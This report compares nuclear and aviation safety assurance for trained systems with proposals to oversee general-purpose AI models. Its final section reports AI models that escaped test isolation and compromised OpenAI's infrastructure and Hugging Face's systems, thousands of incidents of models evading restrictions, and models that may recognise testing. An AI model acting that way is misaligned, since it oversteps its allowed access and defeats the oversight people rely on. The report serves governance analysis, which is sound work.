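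For example, a network could adjust a cooling pump to save electricity while a hard-wired limit kept the flow above a safe minimum. The safety case would then rest mainly on the limit, which the operator could justify under existing standards. This works only when someone can define a safe range. A decision about whether to shut down a reactor is harder to bound, because either choice can be right.

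A network outside the safety systems can still increase the demands on them. The joint paper gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may require the reactor's protection system to act. If that system fails once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one demand a year to five raises its expected failure rate from one in 10,000 years to one in 2,000.

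The regulators sort possible uses by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does on its own.

| | AI advises a person | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Most freedom to deploy | People have less time to step in, so upkeep of the model matters more |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Possible if someone checks each output thoroughly, as with help in designing a safety system | The AI must work, or a more robust system must deal with its failures |

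The table is a way of thinking about risk and does not grant permission for anything. The paper is not formal guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of a use wouldn't bind the other two. But the paper also includes reasons to use AI. An ALARP argument could favour AI if it lets a machine do a hazardous job inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The reduced radiation dose to workers may far outweigh the risk that the machine damages the cabinet.

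### What regulators have tried since

ONR has since examined specific proposals in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and operators discuss a new technology before anyone asks for approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project on systems for inspecting welds and handling radioactive waste. Each system used supervised learning, had one narrow task and stopped learning before use. Participants drafted parts of mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements were good enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would keep meeting them.

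The weld system checks radiographs, which are X-ray-type images, for defects. It first separates clear images from those with defects, then sorts the defects into those that are acceptable and those that need action. A human radiographer reviews every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared images. The developers aim for a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard.

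Ordinary testing can check that target. By the exact form of the 3/n rule, detecting all of 29 representative, independent defects would support the claim. Defects are hard to collect because good manufacturing produces few of them, so developers may have to borrow images from elsewhere or make artificial ones. The system's training and test sets contained no defect-free images, so the tests could not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

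One of the waste systems would pick out particular items for sorting, which people now do by eye. The existing process sends nothing to the wrong place, and the operator wants to work faster without introducing errors. The trained component detects only about 80% of the items. A conventional gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items the component identifies, which should catch many false identifications, but items the component misses may never reach that check. If the system were looking for more radioactive items among low-level waste, each miss could send one to the wrong store, so the operator would need another safeguard.

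ONR found no fundamental reason these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This finding is encouraging but modest, because the project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, the discussions relied on limited information, and the report is not a formal regulatory position. Whether the systems can meet safety requirements depends on designs the operators have not yet completed.

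According to the report, a system that moves to a new use needs a fresh assessment and validation, even if the task looks similar. After a modification, the operator should assess its impact to decide how much of the validation to repeat. That is sensible for a new camera mount, but after retraining a network, the operator would need good evidence before assuming that the effect was small.

International guidance is still developing. ONR's report lists a general guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which covers the AI lifecycle, the use of data and the interface with people. In April 2026, the IAEA was still preparing a technical document on safety and security. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the OECD's Nuclear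 Energy Agency ran its own sandbox on AI for monitoring nuclear plants in real time, and that participants again wrote a mock safety case.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, proposes that operators begin with uses that have little direct effect on safety, such as predicting maintenance. They would then move to systems that conventional monitors can restrain, including a network that could shut down equipment, with a conventional system or a human operator as back-up. Adelard expects the first approvals for low-integrity uses within about five years, and expects control-room systems to become justifiable over three to ten years. In March 2026, it judged that the industry was in the early stages of identifying what research was needed.

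Adelard also suggests that ONR consider replacing the two-part justification with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) about the properties a system must have. Adelard devised the CAE notation, so it has an interest in whether ONR adopts this approach, but it is right that evidence of good production and independent checking doesn't fit a trained component well. With a more detailed argument, reviewers could see exactly which claims lack support. Someone would still have to find evidence for those claims or, as with the UK EPR, build something that makes them unnecessary.

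## Aviation assurance standards and trained systems

Britain's nuclear regulator limits how reliable an operator may claim a computer to be, whereas aviation authorities assign software no reliability figure. They set probability targets for what can go wrong with the aircraft, and require more rigorous software development when an error could do more harm. This mostly means checking code against written requirements, which works poorly when the software's behaviour comes from training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative.

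### From an aircraft hazard to a software level

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's airflow forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. In 1991 one opened while a Lauda Air jet was climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. Safety engineers call an event such as a reverser opening in flight a failure condition.

*AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on the systems of large aircraft, classifies failure conditions by their effects and sets a limit on average probability per flight hour for most classes. The class also normally determines the software level under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

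| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
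| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 | 0 |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from an overall aim of less than one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that allowance, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA introduced such numbers in 1982 and still treats them as a supplement to engineering judgement. A separate, non-numerical rule requires designers to assume that any single part can fail and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic.

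The work follows two standards from the engineering body SAE International. ARP4761 describes the safety analyses, and ARP4754 describes the development process around them. Analysts first list the ways each function could fail and classify the effects. They then work out from the proposed architecture what each part must achieve, and finally check that the finished aircraft achieves it. They also look for common causes, such as a fire that could disable two supposedly independent parts.

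Suppose a thrust reverser can open in flight only if an actuator misbehaves and a separate lock has failed, and each fault occurs once in 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight that starts with both working, the probability is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹. But a broken lock may go unnoticed until mechanics test it. If they test it every 1,000 hours, it will already be broken on about 0.5% of flights. The probability is then 10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 50 times the limit. To meet the limit, the makers could add another lock or have mechanics test this one every 20 hours.

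This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. The authorities therefore rely on development assurance, which the FAA defines as planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C applies this to software and states that reaching an assurance level does not imply any particular failure rate.

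*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) presents aviation certification as proof that complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds. This fairly describes the targets for the aircraft, but it overstates what has been verified about the software. Nobody has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for level A software. Authorities accept the software because experience suggests that the checking required at level A leaves few dangerous errors.

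### What coverage shows about written code

Suppose a requirement says that the reverser may open only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the aircraft is on the ground. The designers decide that "on the ground" means that there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are turning. One line of code then does the job:

open = lever AND (weight OR turning)

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to its code and tests, so they can find requirements that have no code and code that no requirement calls for. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise, known as structural coverage. For level A software, they use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes its core idea as testing every factor that contributes to a decision. The tests must show that each factor can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

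| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels turning | Reverser may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the lever, tests 1 and 3 the weight, and tests 3 and 4 the wheels. If the programmer had forgotten to include wheel speed, the code would pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. If someone had left in an extra condition for use in the workshop, no test based on the requirements would switch it on, and the coverage report would show a gap. The team would then have to remove the condition or justify it.

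Coverage cannot reveal a bad requirement. An aircraft's wheels can keep turning after take-off, so this rule would let the reverser open just after the aircraft leaves the ground. The code follows the rule and passes all four tests, so only the safety assessment could catch the mistake.

### Why coverage says so little about a network

If a network's neurons apply a smooth curve such as tanh, its code has no branches, so one test image can exercise all of it. Replacing the trained parameters with random numbers would ruin the network, but the same image would still give full coverage.

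Many networks, including those of ACAS Xu, instead use a function called ReLU, which in effect switches each neuron on or off, so that each neuron resembles a decision in ordinary code. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) concludes that full coverage is trivial with tanh and intractable with ReLU. Even the small ACAS Xu networks have far too many on-off patterns to test one by one.

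Sun, Huang and Kroening proposed a version of MC/DC for neural networks, in which tests show how each neuron responds to individual neurons in the layer before it. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* argues that this is unlikely to bring much direct benefit, because engineers cannot choose what a neuron represents and can only try to work it out after training. A condition such as "weight on wheels" is worth testing because an engineer chose it to represent a real situation. The paper therefore measures how well the data cover different situations, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

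### Learning assurance, step by step

In a 2021 paper reported by Aviation Today (2021), EASA also reasoned that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process, an approach it called learning assurance. The main challenge, it said, was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new data.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance uses a W. As EASA explains, traditional development assurance still applies to the system as a whole, and new processes apply to the trained part within it. For a camera system that locates a runway, the steps would be roughly as follows:

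1. **Requirements.** Engineers define the operating conditions and turn the system's requirements into measurable ones for the trained part, such as how accurately it must locate the runway's corners.
2. **Data.** They collect and label images, check them, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning plan.** They choose the architecture, the training objective and the measures of success.
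4. **Training.** They train candidate models and select one using the validation data.
5. **Checking what the model learned.** They test the chosen model on data they have kept back. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by storing its parameters less precisely.
7. **Checking the converted model.** They test it on that computer, because the conversion may have changed its answers.
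8. **Checking the data and learning again.** They confirm that the data were adequate and that the earlier steps did what they were supposed to.
9. **Checking the requirements.** They test the trained part against the requirements from the first step.

Most of this would be familiar to a team using AMLAS. The W gives more prominence than AMLAS does to the conversion in step 6, after which the model on the aircraft is no longer exactly the one that passed in step 5. Configuration management and quality assurance apply throughout the process.

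According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the operating conditions contain no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking how much data falls into each. If engineers split four conditions for the runway camera, such as distance and visibility, into ten ranges each, they have 10,000 boxes to fill. With ten conditions, they would have 10 billion. Engineers can rule out impossible combinations, but someone has to justify each exclusion.

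Generalisation is the ability to perform well on new data. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the difference between a model's error rate on n test examples and its true error rate. With 95% confidence, the true rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n) ≈ √(1.5/n)

With 10,000 images the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate could be as high as 3.2% when the measured rate is 2%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 percentage points would take 150 million images. Like the 3/n rule, the bound assumes that the tests are independent and representative.

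EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* treats explainability as two separate needs. Engineers and accident investigators need to understand why a model behaved as it did. Pilots and controllers need information they can use during operations. This may be only a warning that visibility is too poor for the runway camera, which may be of little use to an investigator.

The amount of evidence required depends on the consequences of failure and on how much authority the AI has. In EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A runway camera that only draws a box on the pilot's screen would be Level 1.

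*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives applicants only limited guidance on turning assumptions about how a system will operate into evidence about its trained part. The second stage of AMLAS has a similar weakness.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI specifications for aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, but it has no final rules. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March and the agency had not published its responses by September. The proposal covers general standards for systems that assist or work with people. A second proposal will apply those standards to particular areas of aviation.

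In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal will initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be. EASA also rules out learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits and warns against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings.

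In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which it says adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will recognise it as a means of compliance, so applicants could show they had met the rules by following it. The schedule has slipped from the June 2026 publication target given in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027.

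The working group's page also says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for the systems the first rules would allow. A network with frozen parameters can give the same output every time it gets the same input. The difficulty is predicting its output for untested inputs.

The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses and working with industry on standards, but it does not explain how an applicant can get a network approved. In June 2026 the US transportation department's library published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report on research that ended in 2024. It still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with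 confidence.

### Handing over to a simpler system

Designers can reduce how much they need to prove about a network by adding a run-time monitor, which checks the network while it runs and hands control to a simpler system when something looks wrong. Nuclear regulators favour a similar arrangement. Aviation has the added difficulty that the aircraft is moving, so the monitor must hand over control in time.

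Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second, and the wheels have 4 metres to spare on either side. A conventional monitor uses satellite positioning and a map, and applies the brakes if the aircraft strays 1.5 metres from the centre line. If the network steers 5 degrees off course, the aircraft travels 3 metres past that limit during the monitor's 0.3-second reaction time, then another 25 metres while braking at 2 metres per second squared. Over those 28 metres it drifts a further 28 × sin 5° = 2.4 metres sideways, and it stops with about 10 centimetres to spare.

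At 10 degrees off course, the aircraft would drift 4.9 metres and leave the taxiway. The monitor alone therefore doesn't make the system safe. The designers also have to limit the steering angle, lower the speed or make the monitor react earlier, although a more sensitive monitor would stop more aircraft unnecessarily.

The monitor also has to be very reliable. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors, an undetected error will occur once in 10 million hours. That would meet the limit for a hazardous failure condition, but for a catastrophic one the monitor could miss no more than one error in a million. The monitor should also use different sensors from the network, because snow that makes the network misread a camera image could make a monitor using the same image miss the error.

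ARP4754 lets designers take credit for this kind of independence. If a catastrophe requires separate errors in two independent parts, one part can be developed to level A and the other to a level as low as C. A conventional monitor could be the level A part. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Monitors, mathematical proofs and architectural restrictions each meet only some of the certification objectives.

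Every monitor also depends on a safe fallback. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but one that loses its runway camera on the approach has to climb away or continue with other instruments, and the crew needs enough height and fuel to do so.

### How close a trained function is to approval

The strongest evidence that EASA has considered approving a neural network for an aircraft is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that existing rules don't adequately cover. According to EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), applicants in recent certification projects had proposed systems with an embedded neural network. The special condition applies to small aeroplanes and requires applicants to meet every relevant objective in the agency's 2021 guidance for Level 1 systems. It doesn't name a product or record an approval.

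EASA's later guidance applies parts of the framework to examples, including a visual landing guidance system from the Swiss company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. These examples test the guidance and do not certify the products. Newer candidates also keep the human in charge. One that Ryan describes, a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options and leaves the decision to the pilot. It was a finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference, where attendees voted for the winners.

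ACAS Xa, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, is a partial precedent, and the FAA has published an equipment standard for it. A computer optimised its table of advice, so no engineer wrote the individual entries. But the table came from an explicit mathematical model of aircraft encounters, and engineers can look up any entry, which makes it much easier to examine than a network trained on images.

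### Keeping the evidence attached to the design

Aviation has detailed procedures for handling software errors and changes. Anyone who finds that software departs from its requirements opens a problem report. Engineers then find the cause, correct it, work out what else the correction affects and repeat the relevant tests. A report may remain open when the aircraft is approved, provided the applicant assesses the problem's effect on safety and justifies leaving it unresolved.

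A trained system makes it harder to decide what counts as a problem. If a detector is allowed to miss 7% of pedestrians, one missed pedestrian doesn't breach its requirement. But several missed road workers might reveal a dangerous pattern, as they did in SMIRK. Someone has to look for such patterns before anyone can file a problem report.

Configuration control means recording which versions of the requirements, code, tests and results belong together. For a trained system, the record must also include the data, labels, training settings, final parameters and the tool that converted the model for the aircraft. Without these, investigators may be unable to reproduce the model or find out which change introduced a fault.

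European and American rules classify changes to an approved aircraft design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. Approved companies can often handle minor changes themselves, while major changes generally receive more scrutiny from the aviation authority. Retraining a network may leave the code and written requirements unchanged, so it could look minor in the documents. The developer would need test results to show that the effect on the network's behaviour was also minor.

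Air traffic services have a separate system in which the provider writes a safety case for each change. In *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority tells assessors to confirm first that the provider has identified the full scope of the change, and then to check the riskiest parts, because checking everything is impractical. An assessor records a concern as a deficiency if leaving it unresolved would make the safety case unacceptable, and otherwise as a comment.

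The guide also says that only the final version of the change and its assurance is relevant to the submitted case, however many rounds of development came before. This is sensible when deciding whether a change is safe, but an approved case may not mention any of the unsafe designs that the provider considered and rejected.

### The 737 MAX: the function changed and the assessment did not keep up

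Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when readings of both the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force were high. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major.

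In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions, removed the g-force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. A single faulty angle sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, but Boeing kept the classification.

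That decision allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor, which it could not have done if it had classed the new MCAS as potentially catastrophic. The limit for a major failure condition is 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on catastrophic single failures doesn't apply. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard had not included a false sensor reading, which would have set off several other cockpit warnings at the same time.

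Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a false angle-of-attack reading had triggered the flight-control function MCAS. An international panel convened by the FAA reported that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the design changed, and that MCAS was never presented as a complete function in the certification documents. The transportation department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had been changed to move the tail stabilizer farther, but key certification engineers did not.

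Boeing changed the design after the accidents, though the assessment should have prompted the change earlier. The revised MCAS compares both angle sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

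A reviewer with both versions of MCAS could have compared their limits, 0.6 and 2.5 degrees, and asked whether the old classification still held. Two versions of a trained controller may differ in millions of parameters, none of which is a limit on how far the controller can move the tail. The developer would have to measure that limit again after each round of training, or enforce it with conventional software outside the network.

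## Which nuclear and aviation practices fit general-purpose AI models

After a series of incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests, several groups proposed in 2026 that the United States oversee AI much as it oversees reactors or weapons. These proposals combine practices that work in their original industries under particular conditions. A reactor has one purpose and its design changes slowly, but people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, some of them want to use it to do harm, and its developer may replace it within weeks.

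### The case for borrowing

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are "hostages of one another". If one company pushes ahead recklessly, its rivals may feel compelled to follow, and if it deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, they may take that as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but wants the companies to act sooner, before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. Bhardwaj cites the nuclear industry as one that managed to regulate itself.

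The best-known American example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams to inspect its members' plants. AI developers have a similar motive to cooperate, since a disaster at one company would hurt them all. But the utilities mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by sharing what they learned, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The institute also works alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down.

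*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, puts much less trust in the companies. The government would define the hazards, independent examiners would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences. The reason given is that outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong, when the important decisions have already been made. The Pentagon, by contrast, stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Under the proposal, AI for high-risk military missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use, and contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents.

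In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups also called for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

### Assessors, design authorities and version records

Independent assessors need access to the system, expertise and time. Open-ended use gives them more to assess, but they can concentrate on the worst outcomes, and they are well placed to test the system as a malicious user would. Finding enough time is harder. Claude Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 within two months, so a three-month review of the finished Opus model would have ended after a more capable model had appeared.

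The November proposal would address this by embedding federal examiners in the companies, with full access to facilities and models, to review safeguards during development. The idea comes from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who spend years at one company may come to see its problems the way its managers do. The government would also have to recruit examiners from the same small pool of experts that the developers hire from.

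A design authority is the organisation that understands the whole design and must approve every change to it. The practice depends on one organisation keeping control after delivery. A developer that runs its model on its own computers has more control than an aircraft maker, because it can update or withdraw every copy at once. A developer that releases an open-weight model loses this control, because anyone can download and retrain the model's parameters. Even with a closed model, a hospital that uses it to build a triage tool makes design decisions the developer never sees, so the hospital and the developer each need a named authority for their own part. A design authority is also supposed to know why the design works, but an AI developer can know every choice it made and still be unable to explain much of the model's behaviour.

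Configuration control carries over most easily. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint from a file of parameters, and altering even one parameter will almost certainly change the fingerprint. The record should also include the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filters around it and the tools it can use, since internet access, for example, lets a model do more with the same parameters. Frequent releases make these records more valuable, because investigators need to know which version produced a given test result or incident. The practice of deciding on paper whether a change is minor does not carry over.

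### Learning from incidents

Incident reporting works when people can recognise an incident, have a reason to report it and can expect others to act on it. People notice when an aircraft lands on the wrong runway, but they may not notice when a model does something unauthorised. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Someone who gets help with a weapon from a chatbot will not report it. Developers have the advantage of logs, which can cover far more of a model's activity than a pilot's report covers of a flight.

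OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* shows what a useful report can contain. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Another developer could check its own test environment for the same weaknesses the week the report came out, whereas airlines may need years to modify a fleet.

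Voluntary disclosure depends on what a company wants to reveal. ARI and its co-signatories complain that AI companies have not been fully open about loss of control involving unreleased models.

### Hazard levels and numerical targets

The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories by the harm a release could cause, which depends largely on how much radioactive material they hold. Inspectors can measure plutonium, but evaluators have to use tests to infer a model's ability to help build a weapon. The results depend on the tester's skill, the tools available and whether the model performs as well as it can.

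Under the November proposal, federal agencies would draw up AI hazard levels modelled on these categories and on the biosafety levels used for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. Developers already have something similar in capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would require new safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies and lists these thresholds among their common elements. But each company writes its own thresholds, so a common scale would at least let a regulator compare them.

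Hazard levels work fairly well for open-ended use and malicious users, because they depend on the worst a model could do rather than on what its developer intends. Fixing the safeguards for each level too firmly is risky, however. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to adapt to its setting. A regulator could instead use the level to decide how much evidence to demand, as Britain's regulator does with its classes of nuclear equipment.

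Numerical risk targets fit much less well, because they assume that nobody is choosing the demands on the system in order to defeat it. Suppose a filter wrongly lets through one request for weapons advice in 10,000. ONR accepts that rate for a reactor protection system, which may face only one demand a year, but an attacker with a script might make 10,000 attempts in an afternoon. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

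1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

An attacker who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then publish the wording that worked, and the model may fail nearly every time someone copies it.

Safety engineers have traditionally left attackers to security specialists. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them, and that the two fields differ significantly. Numerical targets can still help where no attacker is involved, such as limiting how often an AI agent deletes files without permission during ordinary work.

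### Approval before operation

A regulator that approves a plant before it operates assumes that the danger begins with operation. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during internal tests, so approval at release would have come too late. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recognises this by listing controls on training and internal use separately from safety evidence before release among its ten gaps in regulation.

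Nuclear regulators require consent at several stages. For AI, one stage could come before the main training run. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run to keep the burden down. Approval at this stage can cover the data, computer security and testing plans, but not abilities the model has yet to gain from training.

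Approval at release still matters, particularly for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterward. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with outside scrutiny increasing as the risk grows. That would limit the slowest process to a few models, though these are also the ones their developers are most eager to release.

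### The case against

Engineers know a good deal from past accidents about how reactors overheat and why aircraft crash. The worst outcomes on the usual lists of AI hazards have not happened, and the lists may omit other hazards. Examiners could spend their time on biological weapons while a model caused serious damage through a hazard to which nobody had assigned a risk level.

AI now has some failure history. *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models evaded restrictions or otherwise behaved in ways evaluators found problematic. Records like these can show how models escape from test environments and which controls need repair. They provide little basis for estimating a failure rate, because the incidents vary in seriousness and the models keep changing.

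The main drawback of nuclear-style assurance would probably be delay. A leading AI model could be obsolete before it finished the year of on-site testing that ONR suggests for a class 1 system. There is also a strategic objection. Steinbock, who disagrees with it, reports that President Trump has cited the need to stay ahead of China when rejecting calls to slow AI development. Scaling the safeguards to the hazard would avoid long delays for most models, but the objection would still apply to the most capable ones.

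Borrowed terms may also inspire unearned confidence. A biosafety level reflects long experience with particular microbes and laboratory equipment, but an "AI hazard level" could sound just as authoritative six months after officials started work on it. An auditor might likewise confirm that a company's controls operate as designed when nobody knows whether they would stop a model that recognises when it is being tested. This is a good reason to be cautious about labels and numbers, but a much weaker objection to version records, incident reports and examiners with access, since other industries learned about failures through practices like these.

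### What current rules require

| Rules | Legal force | Documents | Tests | Proof that findings were acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Company framework and a report on each model | Required, usually with outside evaluators | Partial |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Published framework and a report at release | Developer chooses its own | None required |
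| US testing framework | Voluntary | Not public | Government access before release | Not public |
| White House accord | "Morally binding" | Reports to a board committee | Outside audit of the controls | Companies promise to fix problems, but need not show the public |

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties under the EU's AI Act, and they can follow the Code to show that they comply. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code, illustrates the company-wide document for an imaginary company, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. The report on each model is closer to a safety case, because the developer has to explain in it why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The developer also has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full abilities.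 This comparison can show that the safeguards reduce the risk, but not that a review led to them, since the developer may have planned them before the review.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely one may be. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives it some reason to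 promise only what it can easily deliver.

Federal arrangements are harder to judge. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), which called for a voluntary scheme giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting in August produced the scheme and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. The administration finalised the text without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has to fix what the testers find. The government has also used compulsion. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic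 withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, according to an October analysis by Lawfare.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

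The accord is thus more explicit than SB 53 about acting on findings, but it creates no legal duty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised to name an overseer and suggested a committee of about ten people. Steinbock asks who could make a company stop deployment if an auditor found a dangerous capability, and who would have access to the evidence. The accord leaves both decisions to the company.

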